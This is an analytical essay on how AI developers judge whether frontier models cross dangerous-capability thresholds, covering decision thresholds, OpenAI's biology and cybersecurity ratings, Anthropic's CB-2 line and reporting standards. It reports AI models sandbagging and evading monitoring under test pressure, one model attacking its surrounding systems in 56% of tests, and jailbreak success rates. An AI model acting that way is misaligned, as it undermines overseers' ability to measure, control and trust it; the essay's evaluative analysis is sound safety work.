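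There are reasons to presume that a model is safe. A developer can never fully prove that a model lacks a capability, so strictly requiring proof would block harmless models along with dangerous ones. Withholding a model also does harm, for example to defenders who would have used it to find security flaws before attackers did. On the other hand, the developer holds the model and most of the evidence, while strangers would suffer most of the harm. A developer can also release a withheld model later but can't recall one that people have downloaded.

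These arguments suggest that the burden of proof should vary between models, depending on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### Weighing the two mistakes

Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, *W* the cost of wrongly withholding a safe model, and *R* the cost of a false clearance, which means releasing a dangerous one. Releasing the model has an expected cost of *pR*, and withholding it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*W*. The developer should release only if the first is smaller:

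$$pR < (1-p)W \quad\Rightarrow\quad p < \frac{W}{W+R}$$

If releasing a dangerous model and withholding a safe one are equally bad, the threshold for withholding a model is a 50% chance that it is dangerous. A developer that withholds a model only when it is 95% sure the model is dangerous is acting as if withholding a safe model were 19 times as bad as releasing a dangerous one. A strong presumption of safety implies this ratio, which few people would defend for biological weapons.

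Suppose that a false clearance is 1,000 times as bad as wrongly withholding the model, so that *W* is 1 and *R* is 1,000. The limit is then about 0.1%. Suppose also that the developer starts with a 5% probability that the model is dangerous, and that a clean test cuts the odds of danger tenfold. The odds fall from 1:19 to 1:190, which is a probability of about 0.5%. This is still five times the limit, so the developer should not release the model on this evidence.

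To get below the limit, the tests would have to cut the odds that the model is dangerous about 53-fold. If a dangerous model would succeed at a task once in 100 attempts and an acceptable one once in 200, the model would have to fail 787 attempts in a row. Two tests that each cut the odds tenfold would also be enough if they were independent, leaving a probability of about 0.05%, but not if both could miss the same kind of danger.

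The starting probability matters as much as the test. If the developer had started at 0.5% because the model was small and well behind the leading ones, a single clean test would have lowered the probability to 0.05%. The same test result can therefore justify releasing one model and not another.

One objection to this rule is that nobody knows *R* to within a factor of ten. If a false clearance is only 100 times as bad as wrongly withholding the model, the limit is about 1% and the model in the example passes. Two people who agree about every test result could therefore still disagree about the release because they assume different values of *R*. The rule can't settle that disagreement, but it shows that more testing may not either.

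The rule also shows why it matters who decides. A developer bears most of the losses from withholding its own model, such as sales and ground to rivals, but only part of the harm if the model is dangerous. If it counts only a tenth of that harm, its limit rises from 0.1% to about 1%, and it releases a model that the public would want it to withhold, even if it has read the evidence correctly.

Developers usually have a third option, which is to release the model with safeguards. Suppose the safeguards prevent 90% of the expected harm but reduce the benefit of release by 0.1 because they inconvenience honest users.

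| Decision, when the probability of danger is 0.5% | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Release without safeguards | 5.2 |
| Withhold | 1.0 |
| Release with safeguards | 0.6 |

Safeguards are now the best choice, but only because they are assumed to work well. If they prevented less than about 83% of the harm, withholding the model would be better.

### OpenAI's precautionary "High" ratings

A developer makes a precautionary classification when it applies the safeguards for a capability threshold without having shown that its model has reached that threshold. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give dangerous help with weapons, so it deployed the model under a stronger set of safeguards called ASL-3.

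OpenAI set out plans for stronger safeguards in June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold in biology. The next month it treated ChatGPT Agent as High, although it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI deployed its first model treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

The September 2026 rating of GPT-6 Astra in biology shows how such a decision works. The High threshold is about helping novices, and OpenAI assumes that a lack of practical laboratory skill is one of the main things holding them back. It therefore tests whether a model can spot and fix mistakes in experiments. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four such tests, each with an "indicative threshold" based on how well experts do.

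| Test | Questions | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge (know-how that people rarely write down) | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra exceeded the threshold on three of the four tests, and OpenAI concluded that it should treat the model as High as a precaution. On the tacit-knowledge test, Astra passes the threshold only if refusals don't count as failures. Counting them as successes raises the score by the equivalent of 16 of the 60 questions and probably overstates what the model knows. But OpenAI's decision to count refusals as successes rather than exclude them did not change the outcome, because excluding them would give about 86%,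 which is also above the threshold.

The tests showed that Astra can answer many troubleshooting questions better than most experts, but not that a novice could use it to make a pathogen. The largest public trial with novices found no clear benefit from mid-2025 models on its main laboratory measure. OpenAI judged that high scores on written questions were enough reason to act before better laboratory evidence arrived, and says that further laboratory studies may change its conclusion. Acting on the scores seems right, because if OpenAI is wrong, the harm is some unnecessary refusals.

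OpenAI handled the Critical threshold in biology, which concerns highly dangerous new threats, differently. Astra scored below the threshold on all four tests that OpenAI now uses for this level, and the company concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. Astra came closest on a test of predicting which variants of a gene-therapy virus will assemble properly, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. On a test of ranking how easily coronaviruses enter the cells of different mammals, it scored at most 0.45 against a threshold of 0.75.

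These results support OpenAI's conclusion, but that conclusion depends heavily on the thresholds. OpenAI calls them preliminary and says three of the four were difficult to set. It relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It acknowledges that its evaluations give only a lower bound on what a model can do, whereas the claim that Astra is below Critical requires an upper bound.

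A test that OpenAI was retiring shows why it is risky to treat a low score as proof that a model lacks a dangerous capability. The model had to work out which of five proteins would bind to a target. Random guessing would score about 20%, but Astra scored 0% and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%. When a stronger model does worse than guessing, the cause is probably something other than a lack of biological knowledge.

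A model may also score low on an evaluation because it is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could do this undetected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. This doesn't show that Astra would do so unprompted, and OpenAI's other tests suggest that Astra respects restrictions better than Sol did. Still, if a model can evade monitoring, the absence of detected sandbagging is weak evidence that its low scores reflect its real capabilities.

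### The Critical rating for Astra in cybersecurity

A model meets OpenAI's definition of Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI said on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out this level for Astra, when it had only expert opinions and a few days of preliminary test results. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary.

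By 1 September OpenAI had enough evidence to say that Astra met the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. That score may be inflated, because Astra's training data probably described some of the flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra again did much better than Sol, and it discovered and used two unreported flaws.

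The strongest evidence came from experts who tested Astra on real software without giving it hints. It broke into a widely used browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that the test version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, and it succeeded after 12 more hours. It also took control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

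Irregular's tests for OpenAI were less clear-cut. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

The tests therefore showed that Astra could break into one hardened browser and one hardened operating system. OpenAI judged that this meant Astra could attack "many" critical systems, and that Irregular's failures did not outweigh OpenAI's successes. That judgment is well founded, because a success proves that an attack is possible, while Irregular's failures may have resulted from a more restricted setup. For example, Irregular ran its tests without internet access, whereas OpenAI's experts gave Astra web access and up to 64 copies of itself to share the work.

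The August decision is the more useful precedent because OpenAI acted while it was still uncertain. If it had waited until September to tighten its controls, people inside the company would have used a Critical model under weaker controls for more than three weeks.

### Anthropic's line between CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 and treated it as having reached CB-1, its threshold for help with known chemical or biological weapons, but not CB-2, its threshold for help with novel ones (Anthropic, 2026).

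Anthropic evaluates its leading models with automated tests and with exercises that involve human experts and participants. These can show how good a model's answers and plans are. But nobody can safely run the whole task of developing a new weapon, so Anthropic has to infer from the exercises whether the model could replace the rare expertise and judgment that the task requires.

Anthropic has become less sure of the inference. In June 2026 it judged that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that a version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

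Whether those two statements are consistent depends on how Anthropic words the threshold. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, CB-2 used to describe help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Under version 3.3 of Anthropic's safety framework, a model meets the threshold only if it can substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but the new wording seems harder to meet, because a model could greatly help a team of experts without being able to replace the best specialists in the world. Mythos 5, as Anthropic describes it, might well have crossed the threshold under the old wording.

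Anthropic also gives thresholds less weight than it once did. *Section 2*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, says the framework adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on whether a test rules a capability in or out, and more on an overall assessment of risk. Such an assessment can include evidence that a single threshold would miss, but it is also harder to refute because no particular result contradicts it.

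Despite its CB-2 finding, Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 broader safeguards than CB-1 models such as Opus 5 had received. These also restrict biology research that could do good as well as harm. The extra restrictions would be hard to justify if Anthropic were certain that Opus 5.5 was well below CB-2. They make sense if it thinks the model is unlikely to have reached CB-2 but the harm would be very large if it had. The effect is much like that of OpenAI's precautionary ratings, except that Anthropic strengthened the safeguards without changing the classification.

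In October 2026 Anthropic cleared a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, mainly by comparing it with Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, which had not reached CB-2. Anthropic used only automated tests for chemical and biological weapons, and estimated that Haiku was well below both models in its ability to help develop new ones. It therefore concluded that Haiku had not reached CB-2 either.

This argument is sound if the weaker model is weaker in every way that matters. Haiku did not quite meet that condition, because it was better than Mythos 5.1 at predicting the properties of RNA sequences, though it struggled to design new ones. The argument also depends on the stronger model being safe. In 2025 Anthropic stressed that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but this was little reassurance because Anthropic had been unable to rule out that Opus 4 was dangerous.

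Anthropic next judged a leading model in November, when it again found that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. That same month, OpenAI raised its rating in one area, placing GPT-6.2 Astra at High for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. It had placed Astra below High in September.

### Whether developers explain their conclusions

Critics objected that in their 2025 reports, developers gave test results and a verdict but rarely explained how the results led to the verdict. OpenAI's o3 matched or outperformed experts on most of the company's biology tests, but OpenAI put it below the High capability threshold without saying what result would have put it above. Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests of dangerous knowledge but did not compare them with human scores. OpenAI said that its models solved too few professional-level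 cybersecurity challenges to be dangerous, although one of its products had solved 70% of them.

The critics complained that a reader who saw strong results next to a finding of safety could not tell whether the finding was right. They did not claim that these models were dangerous. Small choices in testing made the problem worse because they could change a score greatly. DeepMind's score on a test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow for several attempts.

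McCaslin and colleagues similarly complained that many reports leave out how the results informed the developer's judgment. In response, they consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies and wrote the STREAM standard, a checklist that developers can follow when writing a report and outsiders can use to grade it.

The checklist has six parts. In its report, a developer should explain which threat a test is relevant to and what result would count for or against a dangerous capability. It should describe the questions, how the testers scored them, and how they drew out the model's abilities. It should give the model's performance with a measure of uncertainty, and compare it with human performance or explain why it can't. In the last part, on interpretation, the developer should connect its conclusion to the evidence, say what would prove that conclusion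 wrong, and predict how well models will do in the near future. It should also disclose how long its staff had to interpret the results before release and whether they disagreed about them.

Some of these details could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers leave those details out of the public report, show them to an independent body such as an AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that body in the report. This removes the most common excuse for vague reports, but it works only if the body has the time and expertise to check the details.

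The Astra system card is much better by this standard than the reports of 2025. For each biology test at the High level, OpenAI explains how the test relates to the threat, gives the number of questions and states a threshold. Three thresholds come from experts who took the tests, including 36 virologists for one and 19 scientists for another. Readers can see how three scores above their thresholds led to a precautionary rating.

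OpenAI's reasoning has gaps. It doesn't explain why a model that troubleshoots as well as a good expert would give meaningful help to a novice, or what laboratory result would make it withdraw the rating. For the Critical level, it doesn't say what the chosen scores would mean for someone designing a pathogen, and its conclusion refers only to its own four tests. Yet the same card reports that SecureBio tested a version without refusal training and got the first response to earn full marks on a test of evading the checks that DNA suppliers use to stop dangerous orders. SecureBio doubted that the response would work in practice, which may be why OpenAI gave it no weight, but OpenAI doesn't say so.

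The finding on self-improvement is the closest to the old pattern. Astra fixed 32 of 41 real bugs (78%) from OpenAI's own research. OpenAI says this was below its threshold for High, but doesn't state the threshold in its discussion of the result. The 2025 criticism therefore still applies to the findings that matter most, those that allow OpenAI to do without further safeguards. OpenAI explains these in less detail than findings of danger, which already lead to more caution.

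STREAM would help only partly, because its first version covers only question sets and similar benchmarks in chemistry and biology. It doesn't cover cybersecurity or expert exercises, though an appendix gives some preliminary guidance on human uplift trials. As models outgrow the question sets, developers' most important judgments increasingly depend on evidence the standard doesn't yet cover.

### What a developer must show once an inability claim fails

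Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, told Transformer in early 2025 that inability arguments would fail within about a year. He was roughly right for several thresholds. Chan said that the argument then changes from "the AI cannot do dangerous things" to a claim that it can't do them while people are watching it very closely.

A developer in this position needs two sets of test results to make the right decision, as Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*. Tests without safeguards estimate what an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards, and tests with them show how hard that is.

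| Without safeguards | With safeguards | What follows for release |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous capability found | Refuses reliably | Probably safe to offer online or as a download |
| No dangerous capability found | Often complies | May be safe, but the next model will need better safeguards |
| Dangerous | Refuses reliably | May be safe online with restrictions, but not as a download |
| Dangerous | Often complies | Not safe to release in any form without stronger safeguards |

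A dangerous-capability evaluation is still useful when it finds a danger, because it shows how much harm the safeguards have to prevent. Safeguards that were adequate when the danger was unlikely may be far too weak once it is certain. In the earlier example, the model had a 0.5% probability of being dangerous, and safeguards that prevented 83% of the harm were enough to justify release. If tests then establish that the model is dangerous, and its benefits are still worth 1, the safeguards have to prevent more than 99.9% of the harm.

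To show that safeguards are this good, a developer has to prove another negative, that attackers won't find a way through. Bowen and colleagues point out that tests with safeguards in place give only a lower bound on the harm, because people keep inventing new ways round the safeguards. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. If each attempt had an 8.5% chance of working, an attacker would have an about even chance of success after eight tries. OpenAI has other layers of protection behind the refusals, so its argument has to cover all the layers together, including whether one attack could defeat several of them.

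The developer also has to consider harm that no user asked for. OpenAI says its safeguards must cover unauthorised actions by the model, during development as well as after release. To test for this, it gave models the chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. In a revision of the system card six days after Astra's release, OpenAI said that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

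OpenAI's leaders decided that the safeguards were good enough after reading an internal report. The public has a summary of that report. Their standard was that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI has good reason to keep some details of its safeguards from attackers, but it could say how much risk it considers acceptable without helping them. Outsiders could then judge whether the evidence shows that the risk is within that limit.
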